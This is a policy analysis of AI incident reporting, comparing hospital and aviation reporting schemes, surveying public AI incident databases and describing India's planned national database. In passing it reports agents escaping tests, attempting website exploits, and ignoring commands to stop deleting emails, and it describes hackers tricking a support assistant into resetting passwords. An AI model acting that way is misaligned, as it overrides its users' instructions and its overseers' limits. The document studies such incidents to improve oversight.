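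The hospital study, *Rates of safety incident reporting in MRI* by Mansouri, Aran and colleagues (2016), analysed 1,290 incident reports about MRI scans at one medical centre. Its abstract gives about 75% for no harm, 24% for minor or temporary harm and 0.8% for major harm or death. Only the last figure agrees with Wei and Heim's version. There were 969 reports of no harm and 317 of harm, a ratio of about three to one. Nearly half of the 969 did affect the patient in some way, so they weren't near misses in the strict sense of errors caught in time. The reports also may not reflect what actually happened on the wards, because many incidents can go unreported, as in the Swedish study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *MRI safety survey finds two-thirds of incidents go unreported* (2021).

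The figure of 300 comes from Wald and Shojania, but they give a range of 3 to 300. Their range covers both near misses and "no harm events", in which an error reaches the patient but luck prevents an injury. They draw on Barach and Small, who give the same range for near misses alone and cite three earlier works: an essay on how organisations learn from rare events, a paper on the attributes of medical reporting systems, and a study of a computer program for handing patients over between doctors. None of these appears to be an attempt to measure the ratio across medicine.

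Other estimates differ even more. *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites about 7,700 near misses for each serious accident. A well-known "law" from industrial safety gives 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for each major injury, but *Quality indicators for ICU* points out that this was only an estimate. Much of the variation arises because authors count different things as harm.

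Near misses very probably outnumber harmful incidents, but by how much matters for staffing. If an AI incident office received 40 reports of harm a year, a ratio of 3 would imply 120 near misses and a ratio of 300 would imply 12,000, and the office would need a completely different staff for each. It might also receive far fewer near-miss reports than either figure. At a South African hospital described in *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital*, near misses made up only 9.5% of reports and harmful incidents 72.5%, because people mostly report what has visibly gone wrong.

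AI developers can record near misses more easily than nurses can, because software can log every blocked action without anyone filling in a form. Someone still has to read the reports, however. Dixon and Frase (2024) proposed a federated system in the CSET paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, with an easy channel for the public alongside compulsory and voluntary reports. Near misses fit best among the voluntary reports, at least until the office receiving them knows how many it can read.

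### Confidential or public

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

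The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme the following year. It then decided it would learn more if the reports went to NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Anyone may report, though most reports come from people who work in aviation, such as pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

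According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They can phone the reporter to clear up details. They then send back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and remove other identifying details. They add the most useful reports to a public database and destroy the originals. If a report reveals a hazard, they alert someone with the power to fix it, since NASA doesn't have that power. After one alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge the painted X on a closed piece of pavement.

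The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It received 90,100 in 2014, fell to 65,656 in 2020 during the pandemic, and reached 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026 the total exceeded 2.3 million, and NASA had issued over 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. The growth in reports doesn't show that flying has become more dangerous or that the system saves lives. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

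The argument for copying this confidentiality in AI is that the people who know most about a failure often helped to cause it, or work for the company that did, so they will stay quiet if they expect someone to name them. Wei and Heim find that fear of identification and reprisals is a main reason why individuals don't report, and that it persists even in anonymous systems, so promising confidentiality may not be enough. Barach and Small suggest offering full anonymity at first and moving away from it once people trust the system and see results. The FAA can point to decades in which NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality, but a new AI office would have no such record.

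The argument also assumes that a lesson remains useful without the names. This is true of a badly drawn chart, which can mislead any pilot, but in frontier AI, removing a company's name may not conceal its identity. If an office published an account of the Hugging Face breach without names, readers would still know that it meant OpenAI. The office could share the full account only with other developers, in confidence, and later publish a vaguer version along with similar cases. Outside researchers would then have to trust the office's account of what happened.

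The last assumption is that the public loses little when an office withholds names, and this is where aviation and AI differ most. A pilot doesn't need to know which airline misread a chart, but a hospital needs to know which triage tool is failing so that it can stop using it. A defender of confidentiality can reply that an office should name the product and protect the person who reported it. That works well if the reporter is a nurse or an engineer, but not if it is the company that makes the tool, because naming the product also identifies the company.

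Individuals therefore have a much stronger claim to confidentiality than companies. A company can still ask for a delay while it fixes a security flaw, or for trade secrets to be removed, but it has a weak case for hiding from its customers that its product hurt someone.

### Free of blame

Confidentiality alone wouldn't protect a company from a regulator that knows who it is. The argument for a safe harbour is that people withhold reports or make them vague because they fear that a candid report will be used as evidence against them. On this argument, an authority gives up little by promising not to use a candid report against the reporter, because it would never have received the report without that promise.

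Some evidence suggests that fear discourages people from reporting incidents. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. The doctors might not act as they said, but Barach and Small note that reporting in aviation fell noticeably when trust between the parties broke down.

The claim that an authority gives up little is easier to dispute. A company that expected a journalist to expose an incident next week could report it today and claim protection. Liability also gives companies a reason to be careful and compensates victims. A safe harbour that blocked every lawsuit could leave the 310 bank customers who missed a rent or loan payment unable to recover their losses.

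A narrow safe harbour answers most of this objection, and the FAA's is narrower than its reputation suggests. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the FAA won't use a report made to NASA, or information derived from it, in enforcement unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke the rules. It waives the fine or suspension only if the pilot meets four conditions, which the table compares with a possible version for AI.

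| FAA's condition | A possible version for AI companies |
|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | The company didn't knowingly ignore a required safeguard |
| It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person is unqualified | It involved no crime, and nobody died or suffered serious harm |
| The FAA has found no violation by that person in the past five years | The regulator has found no similar violation in recent years |
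| The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it | The company reported within a set time of when it knew or should have known |

The words "should have known" would matter a great deal in AI, where most existing deadlines start at discovery. Under the FAA's wording, a regulator could refuse the waiver by arguing that Anthropic should have noticed the false police tip long before late September.

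Because the FAA's waiver excludes accidents, it mostly covers events in which nobody got hurt and rarely conflicts with a victim's claim. It also covers only the agency's own penalties. Lawmakers who wanted more candour about serious AI incidents would have to go further, for example by barring the report itself from court. Victims could still use the company's logs and emails, but they would have to know to ask for them.

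IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which summarises a paper led by Noam Kolt, proposes both liability safe harbours and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. For voluntary schemes, it suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually if they take part in good faith. This would give a company a reason to keep reporting after its first embarrassing case.

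### A company's decision in numbers

A simple model shows how these measures affect a company's decision whether to report. Suppose the company values the benefits of reporting, such as goodwill and help with the problem, at *B*, and reporting has an expected cost *L*, including lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. If the company conceals the incident, it has a probability *p* of being found out and paying a penalty *F*.

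Reporting is worth *B* − *L* to the company, and concealment is worth −*pF*. The company therefore reports if *B* + *pF* is greater than *L*. The amounts in the table are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Situation | *B* | *p* | *F* | *L* | *B* + *pF* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 10% | 20 | 5 | 3 | Conceals |
| Higher fine | 1 | 10% | 50 | 5 | 6 | Reports |
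| Better detection | 1 | 30% | 20 | 5 | 7 | Reports |
| Safe harbour | 1 | 10% | 20 | 2.5 | 3 | Reports |
| Slightly higher fine and weaker safe harbour | 1 | 10% | 30 | 3.5 | 4 | Reports |
| Small fine, certain detection | 1 | 100% | 1 | 5 | 2 | Conceals |

From the starting point, the government could change the company's decision by raising the fine above $40 million, raising the chance of discovery above 20%, or cutting the cost of reporting below $3 million. It could also combine two smaller changes, neither of which would be enough alone.

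The last row uses California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The model multiplies the fine by the chance of discovery, so better detection achieves little when the fine is small. At that level, even a company certain to be caught would save money by hiding the incident. In practice, bad publicity and multiple violations could make *F* much higher.

The model leaves out several things that would change the result. One is that a company whose hidden incident is exposed usually faces the lawsuits and lost customers as well as the penalty. If it would face all of *L*, it reports when *B* + *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. At the starting point the right-hand side falls from 5 to 4.5, which still isn't enough to make the company report, but at higher chances of discovery the reduction is large. The simple model therefore overstates the temptation to hide incidents that are likely to come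 out anyway.

A bigger omission is the option of sending a vague report. Suppose such a report brings the company a benefit of $0.5 million and costs it $1 million, because it contains nothing a plaintiff could use. At the starting point the company expects to lose $4 million from a candid report, $2 million from concealment and $0.5 million from the vague report, so it sends the vague one. Raising the fine for concealment to $50 million would not change this choice, but a safe harbour that cut the cost of a candid report below $1.5 million would, as would a large enough penalty for leaving information out. This is the best argument for pairing a reporting duty with a safe harbour, since a fine for silence can ensure only that the office receives a report, however vague.

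The model also assumes that the company knows about the incident. A heavy penalty for concealment may encourage a company to monitor its systems less closely, because it can't conceal an incident it hasn't found. People within a company may also disagree about whether to report. An engineer may want to report an incident when the legal department doesn't, and *p* rises if the law protects her when she goes to the authorities herself.

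The model also doesn't establish what a government should do. Part of *L* is compensation that the company owes to people it has hurt, and reducing *L* by taking that money from them would be a poor way to encourage reporting.

### Would aviation's system work for AI?

Copying the design of NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation may not produce the same results in another industry. NASA runs a similar system for close calls on US railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some of those later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI differs from aviation in several ways that could also lead to low participation.

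There are few frontier developers, so a government could bring most of them together to agree on the rules, much as the FAA involved the industry early in designing ASRS. But having so few also makes it easy to guess which company a report came from. There are far too many deployers, such as hospitals, banks and employers, to negotiate with, but each could report without being easily identified.

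Rivalry is a more serious obstacle. Wei and Heim think competition may discourage AI developers from sharing information voluntarily, and note that developers have been reluctant to disclose details of their models and training data. Airlines weren't always open with each other either, as the warning that never reached TWA's pilots shows. Barach and Small write, though, that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators' fear of a single catastrophe and its consequences for them all outweighed their objections to reporting near misses. AI developers might come to see their position the same way, and it would be better if they did so before a serious accident.

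Pilots can usually explain what they did. A captain can write that she misheard an altitude, and NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots or controllers, will understand how that happened. An engineer whose agent has broken out of a test often can't say why it did. Investigators would need the logs and the model itself, as in the case of the frozen accounts. A reporting system that destroys the original records would therefore lose the most useful evidence.

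AI engineers also have no professional licence that a government could offer to protect. The FAA's waiver appeals to pilots because the agency can suspend the certificates they need to fly. AI engineers are more likely to fear losing their jobs, so protection against their employers would matter more to them than protection against a regulator. Some of the FAA's other reporting programmes depend on labour unions, which Wei and Heim describe as virtually non-existent in the AI industry.

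The people in an aviation near miss usually know that it happened, and a pilot has a personal interest in reporting a confusing approach that she may have to fly again. Many people harmed by AI never find out that it was involved. A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool may receive the same email as every other rejected applicant, and the employer may believe that the tool is working well. Neither a fine nor a safe harbour would produce a report, because neither she nor the employer knows of a problem. Someone would first have to compare the tool's decisions about men and women.

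## Public databases of AI incidents and what has been learned from them

Most public records of AI incidents come from people who had no duty to report them. A journalist writes about an incident, and a volunteer or software then files the article in a database. The main exception is US road safety, where the regulator requires companies to report crashes. Together, these collections hold more than 20,000 records. They give a fairly good idea of what kinds of things go wrong but a poor idea of how often. There are few documented cases of a record leading someone to change a product or a rule.

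### Five ways to collect records

| Collection | How records arrive | Who checks them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a published account | Human editors | 1,366 incidents in March 2026; numbering at 1853 or higher by late 2026 |
| OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software scans the news | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |
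| AIAAIC | Curators collect public accounts | Human curators | Probably well over 1,000 incidents |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations submit in confidence | MITRE | Records go only to members |
| US crash reports | Named companies must report | Nobody before publication; the regulator follows up some cases | About 9,100 first reports expected a year |

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Editors give each submission a new incident number or add it to an existing incident. AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The word "alleged" matters because the editors work mainly from what other people have published. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists 5,499 reports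 for 1,366 incidents, about four each.

In the OECD's monitor (AIM), language models sort events in a news feed into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, and AI also writes the summaries. By the OECD's count, AIM is about ten times the size of AIID, but much of the difference comes from how AIM counts. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged AIM with AIID and AIAAIC to get 9,001 incidents since 2016. Only 6,129 of these came from AIM, roughly a third of its total, because the paper excluded duplicates and events in which AI had done no harm.

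AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, so the database also covers public disputes and systems that aren't AI. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes AIAAIC as manually curated. AIAAIC and AIID together supplied 2,872 of the 9,001 merged incidents. Since AIID's numbering had reached only 1828 by mid-November, AIAAIC must have supplied at least 1,000 that AIID lacked.

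In 2024, MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, launched a scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents. Organisations tell MITRE about attacks on their AI systems and other failures, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing the reports to other members. This suits companies that want to warn others without embarrassing themselves, but outsiders can't count or check the records.

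The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers self-driving vehicles and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human stays alert. Companies must report a serious crash within five days of hearing about it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. An unverified allegation in a lawsuit or news story is enough to start the five-day period.

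The order names 106 companies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that they will report 3,704 driver-assistance crashes and 5,425 automated-driving crashes a year, at about two hours of work per report. IIHS (2026), an insurer-funded research institute, calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles.

Mandatory reporting captures events that no journalist would write about. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) found 191 reported crashes in which another vehicle or object had backed into a self-driving one. A database built from news would have very few of these, but it can cover deepfake scams, false arrests and chatbot incidents, for which the United States has no equivalent of NHTSA's order.

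### One flooded road in two databases

On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reached a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The flood swept it into a waterway.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One car entering one flooded road | The recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis |
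| Date | 20 April, the day of the event | 12 May, when the recall was in the news |
| Injuries | None reported | "At least one injury" |
| Harmed parties or type of harm | Waymo and road users | Physical injury |
| Author | A named editor | A language model |

The injury in the OECD's record is probably an error. The summary in the OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis in U.S* (2026) mentions an injury, but the explanation below it refers to potential harm "even if no accidents are reported yet." The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1544* (2026) and Waymo's filing with the regulator both describe the car as unoccupied. A researcher searching AIM for injuries caused by self-driving cars would still find this case and might count it.

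The explanation also classes the event as an incident because it could have caused harm, but under the OECD's own definition that would make it a hazard. "Incident" may still be the right label, since the flood presumably damaged the car and property damage counts as harm.

AIID's record is more accurate, but the editor didn't create it until 18 June, while AIM already had an entry in May. One case isn't enough to establish how often either database is wrong. The OECD warns that information in AIM doesn't represent its official views.

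### Sorting incidents into types

The databases use several classification schemes. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, which AIID uses, sorts incidents by the harm they caused. The OECD tags each event with details including the industry, the people affected and the type of harm. Researchers at MIT list 24 types of risk in seven domains. Their second scheme records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was deliberate, and whether it happened before or after release.

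None of these was designed for AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* proposes also recording how each failure happened, using a list of agent security risks from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. Analysts could then distinguish agents that attackers hijacked from agents that misused a tool on their own.

How an AI incident is classified depends heavily on the scheme used. In 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords and took over well-known people's Instagram accounts. Under MIT's list, this is a security vulnerability. AIID lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, so a study of deployers' behavior based on AIID would include some criminals. Allmendinger and colleagues, who used the EU's legal definitions, linked the incident only to Meta.

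Language models now do much of this sorting. Allmendinger and colleagues compared a model's labels for 100 incidents with a human's and found agreement of 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models agreed with each other less on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84) than on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90). MIT's tracker uses language models to classify AIID's records under five schemes, with no manual review. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers to find out whether the models' labels are good enough to use unreviewed.

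### Uncertain facts, repeated events and missing dates

AIID's editor, Daniel Atherton, publishes a summary of new records every three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026, and the list shows most of the difficulties of cataloguing incidents.

Most of the titles contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly", because the editors often can't establish whether a video was a deepfake or whether a chatbot influenced a killer. Sometimes even the victim doesn't know which AI was involved. In October 2026, AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during another company's safety tests. According to the AI Incident Database's front page, Epoch named no models or developers because it hadn't independently verified which were involved. This was responsible, but it leaves other users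 of those models without a warning.

Repeated events are hard to count. AIID gives a single number to several occasions when Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones in Arizona and California, but it gives separate numbers to two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart, because they belonged to different companies. AIID also groups "variants", further cases with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first one. AIM sometimes combines events that have much less in common. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) covers test drivers hurt by sudden braking, disruption of emergency services, and a fatal collision in a single record.

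Incident dates are often missing or inaccurate. Of the 9,001 merged incidents, only 4,276 had a known date on which the harm began. Where researchers knew both this date and the database's date, the database's was later by a median of 117 days, and by more than 485 days in a quarter of cases. For the Instagram case, Allmendinger and colleagues put the start at 17 April, while AIID gives 31 May. At least three of the 148 incidents on Atherton's list have no date. Another entry, about an earthquake warning system in Turkey, is dated 3 February 2023, although the earthquake struck on 6 February.

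These errors rarely matter to someone reading about one case, but they could easily put an incident on the wrong side of the date a law took effect, which matters a great deal when checking whether incidents became less common afterward.

An editor's interests also affect which incidents a database includes. After noticing deepfakes around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 in his category for political influence operations. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country. The search was still useful because it preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored.

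### What researchers have found

Allmendinger and colleagues used the merged records to test whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI later causes. US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and found 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after. In half of these, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

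Whether the filings covered a type of risk depended heavily on who was harmed. They did so for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and wrong answers, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this doesn't seem to be because companies learned from their own failures. Of the 972 times a company began disclosing a new type of risk, only 6% followed a similar incident of its own in the previous year. Most companies started warning about AI after ChatGPT came out.

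The 50% figure favors the companies because the study could count a vague sentence as disclosure. For example, it counted Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" as covering Bing Chat's false statements. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, which is probably the study's most useful finding for designing a reporting system.

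The merged data also show a gap that a duty on developers might not close. Malicious use accounted for 43% of the 9,001 incidents, and in nearly half of those cases the records named no company that had provided or deployed the AI. The developer of a voice-cloning tool, for example, has no particular reason to change it if nobody knows that a fraudster used it.

Wiacek's team at NHTSA read the reports on 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. Among cars and other light vehicles, rear-end collisions were the most common type, with 446 cases. In 97% of these, another vehicle hit the automated one. In about 60% of crashes with the automated system on, the vehicle was stationary.

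The numbers are evidence that human drivers cause nearly all of these crashes, but a car that stops where no human would can also cause a rear-end collision. Investigators would have to look at individual cases to determine whether the car that was hit should have stopped.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 9,705 news articles from AIID, AIM and AIAAIC to classify how organisations responded to incidents. It includes only responses that became public, so a company that quietly fixed its product would appear to have done nothing.

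*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of why incidents happen "nascent" in AI safety. One approach it describes is fault-tree analysis, in which an investigator starts from the harm and works back through the combinations of failures that could have produced it. A 2024 demonstration used language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports, but determining which one is correct usually requires the logs.

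### Recalls and rule changes

The flood in San Antonio quickly led to a recall. According to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded on the day of the event by restricting where its cars could drive in bad weather. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, and on 6 May the company filed a report covering 3,791 driving systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers an earlier recall over cars that moved off too soon near stopped school buses, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the recall over cars that drove into construction zones.

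It is less clear that incident reporting deserves the credit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) attributes the discovery of the flaw to federal regulators, but no regulator appears in the chronology before Waymo's board made its decision. Waymo owned the car and had its data, so it didn't need a database to find out what had happened. The public filing was more useful to everyone else. A rival can read in it that the cars might "slow but not stop" for floodwater on faster roads, and test its own cars for the same flaw.

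Allmendinger and colleagues give a few more examples of companies acting after an incident. Cruise, another robotaxi company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. The researchers attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

The clearest documented case of accumulated reports changing a rule is NHTSA's revision of its own crash reporting rule. After reading thousands of crash reports, NHTSA concluded that reports of minor bumps were less likely to give it anything to act on. An agency needs to have received many reports before it can safely decide which ones to stop requiring. In 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many cases in which another vehicle had hit a stationary robotaxi and done little damage. Together with other changes, this cut the estimated paperwork from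 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

NHTSA also says that its driver-assistance reports have informed "numerous" investigations, which can lead to recalls, but it doesn't name these investigations in its notice. Entries in news-based databases have led to recalls, product changes or rules even more rarely. Some influence may go unrecorded, because an engineer who reads about an incident and adds a test has little reason to announce it.

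### Why counts are not rates

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in one year and 40 million the next, while incident reports rise from 100 to 200.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
| Incident reports | 100 | 200 |
| Reports per million conversations | 10 | 5 |

Incident reports can double even as each conversation becomes less risky. If use quadruples over the same period, there are half as many reports per conversation. The risk per conversation has also halved if people report the same share of incidents throughout.

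That condition matters a lot. Suppose people reported 10% of incidents in the first year, so that 1,000 actually occurred, or 100 per million conversations. If journalists then lost interest and the share fell to 5%, the 200 reports in the second year would represent 4,000 incidents, and the risk would still be 100 per million. If the share instead rose to 20%, the 200 reports would represent 1,000 incidents, and the risk per conversation would have fallen by three quarters.

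Counts still matter for some purposes. An incident office needs more staff if twice as many people are getting hurt, even if the product is safer than it was. A hospital deciding whether to buy the product needs the injury rate instead.

Public databases rarely contain the data needed to calculate an incident rate. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year in the AI Incident Database (AIID) until 2022 and 362 in 2025. AI use grew enormously over that period, so these figures can't show whether AI became more or less dangerous to use. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) adds that the totals for past years keep changing as editors add old incidents.

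Comparing shorter periods doesn't help much. Atherton reported 108 new incidents for the three months to January 2026 and 148 for May to July, a rise of 37%. Without the 15 Kosovo cases, the rise would have been 23%. AIM also gives incidents as a proportion of all AI news. That proportion has fallen, but this could be because journalists wrote more about AI companies' share prices.

Even compulsory reports have this problem. Reported crashes of automated light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, but companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drove. Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect mileage. It refused, saying its reporting order is meant to give early warning of possible defects, not to allow "apples-to-apples" comparison. Companies whose cars send back detailed data also learn of more crashes, so they may report more than companies that rely on customer complaints.

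### What the databases miss

News-based databases contain the incidents that journalists found interesting. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself gets worldwide coverage, while a benefits system that underpays thousands of people by a small amount may get none. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the databases overrepresent large companies and those in English-speaking countries. AIM does include articles in other languages, but Atherton, a single editor searching the press in Kosovo, found more than a dozen incidents, which suggests that the databases can still miss many. There is no obvious reason why a similar search in Albania or Bolivia would find fewer.

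Near misses are scarce for a different reason. Events without a victim seldom become news stories. AIID's definition does include near harm, and its recent entries include an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite her commands to stop. Such cases reach the database only when someone involved talks about them publicly. Noam Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024, in the paper that IAPS summarised, that these databases don't track near misses at all, which is too strong for AIID. NHTSA has considered requiring companies to report near misses but declined because of the extra work for them.

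*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that so much harm goes unreported that even a database which overcounts some incidents is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This is plausible for deepfake scams, since most victims never speak to a journalist. It is a less safe assumption for deaths involving robotaxis. The press covers these closely, so a few duplicates or injuries wrongly recorded as deaths could push the count above the true figure.

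Some failures leave nobody in a position to report them. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes incident reporting as passive monitoring, meaning that the authority waits for others to bring it information. The Turkish earthquake entry in AIID illustrates the difficulty. Google's alert system reportedly underestimated the earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people, who had no way of knowing that night that their phones should have sounded an alarm.

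## India's plan for voluntary codes and a national incident database

In November 2025, India's government published a plan to combine voluntary commitments for AI developers with a national database of AI incidents. Companies, regulators and the public would report to the database directly, so officials wouldn't have to rely on news coverage. A year later the database apparently hadn't opened, and the minister responsible had concluded that India needed an AI law as well.

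### From complaints to a database

The plan began with a narrower idea. According to Raju and Ravindran, the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, recommended in 2021 that anyone harmed by an AI decision should have a way to seek redress. Redress may help the person who complains, but it would not warn a hospital in Chennai that a tool had failed in Delhi.

In January 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published a subcommittee's draft report for comment. The subcommittee wanted a new Technical Secretariat to run a database of problems that AI had caused in practice, so that the country could avoid repeating them. The ministry received more than 2,500 submissions and appointed a committee to write the final version, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The committee kept the database but didn't name anyone to run it. In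 January 2026 the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser took up the idea again in a white paper on "techno-legal" governance, which means building legal requirements into software.

A small group of people wrote most of these documents. Balaraman Ravindran sat on the subcommittee, chaired the committee and co-wrote a separate proposal for the database. Avinash Agarwal of the telecoms department, another committee member, co-wrote a detailed design for the database. The agreement among the documents is therefore weak evidence that independent experts would reach the same conclusions.

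### What developers should do

Under the guidelines, developers and deployers should:

- obey existing Indian law, and demonstrate this when a regulator asks
- adopt voluntary principles, codes and standards on matters such as privacy, security and fairness
- set up a channel for complaints about AI harms and resolve them within a reasonable time
- publish transparency reports on the risks to people and society in India, or send them confidentially to regulators if they contain sensitive information
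- explore technical tools, such as software that detects bias

This is closer to an outline than a code. A company in India could test a chatbot for one afternoon and still claim to have followed the guidelines, whereas the EU code gives an example of how many days outside testers should get. The committee left the detail to India's AI Safety Institute or similar bodies, which it wants to write guidance notes and model codes that explain how existing laws apply to AI. It cited the G7 code as an example of a voluntary commitment.

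The committee hopes that reputation and rewards will make up for the lack of penalties. Companies could certify themselves, auditors or standards bodies could validate the results, and competitors and civil society could report companies that break their promises. Companies that adopt safeguards might get public recognition, technical help, investment or access to a regulatory sandbox, where they can try out new products under looser rules. Sector regulators may later make some of the measures compulsory. The complaints channel could be one of the first to become compulsory, since the committee lists it among the guidelines for industry but elsewhere recommends that the government mandate it.

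### Who oversees the plan

| Body | Role in the plan |
|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Coordinates policy across ministries and regulators, with the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair |
| Technology & Policy Expert Committee | Advises the group |
| AI Safety Institute | Tests AI systems, drafts standards and advises regulators and companies |
| IT ministry | Leads on AI overall |
| CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency | Monitors weaknesses in AI systems in critical sectors |
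| Sector regulators, such as the central bank | Make and enforce rules in their own fields |
| Standards bodies | Write common definitions and test procedures |

Only the regulators and ministries can punish anyone, because the committee chose to govern the uses of AI through existing authorities rather than regulate the technology itself. It argued that existing laws already cover many of the harms. For example, someone who impersonates a person with a deepfake may break both the criminal code and the Information Technology Act. A general AI law would also add to the burdens on an industry that the government wants to grow, and one of the committee's seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint".

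The committee acknowledged gaps. It wants a review of the law on prenatal testing, because someone could use an AI model that reads scans to find out the sex of a foetus and enable an illegal abortion.

The argument for relying on existing laws is stronger for punishing violations than for detecting them. A ban on discriminatory hiring does little to help a rejected applicant who never learns that software made the decision. The incident database is the part of the plan that could reveal such cases, if somebody reports them.

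### What the database would hold

Public bodies, companies, regulators and individuals could report to the database. Officials would use the records to learn what kinds of harm AI causes in India, how it contributes to them, and when and why they tend to happen. The committee also wants the database to include securely stored classified intelligence on disinformation, cyberattacks and similar threats that involve AI. The classified material would need to be kept carefully separate from the public's reports, and the committee gives little detail on how to do this.

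The guidelines contain two different definitions of an incident. The main text uses the OECD's, which requires harm but covers deliberate misuse. The glossary's definition also includes events that only might have caused harm or infringed someone's rights, but the AI system must have failed or done something that nobody intended or expected. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted by mistake would be an incident under the glossary's definition but only a hazard under the OECD's. A deepfake scam would count under the OECD's definition but not the glossary's, because the software did what the criminal wanted. Since deepfakes are among the government's main worries, the database should probably start from the OECD's definition and add near misses to it.

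The committee wants companies' complaints channels to stay separate from the database. This would keep billing disputes out of the national records, but a company could receive 500 similar complaints about its AI system without any of them reaching the database. A rule for reporting such patterns to the database would help.

### Whether a report can bring a penalty

The committee wants companies to report confidentially and "without the threat of penalties". This is a design goal and gives no one legal protection. The committee also wants regulators to enforce the law whenever the use of AI has broken it, but doesn't explain what happens if a regulator learns of a violation from a report.

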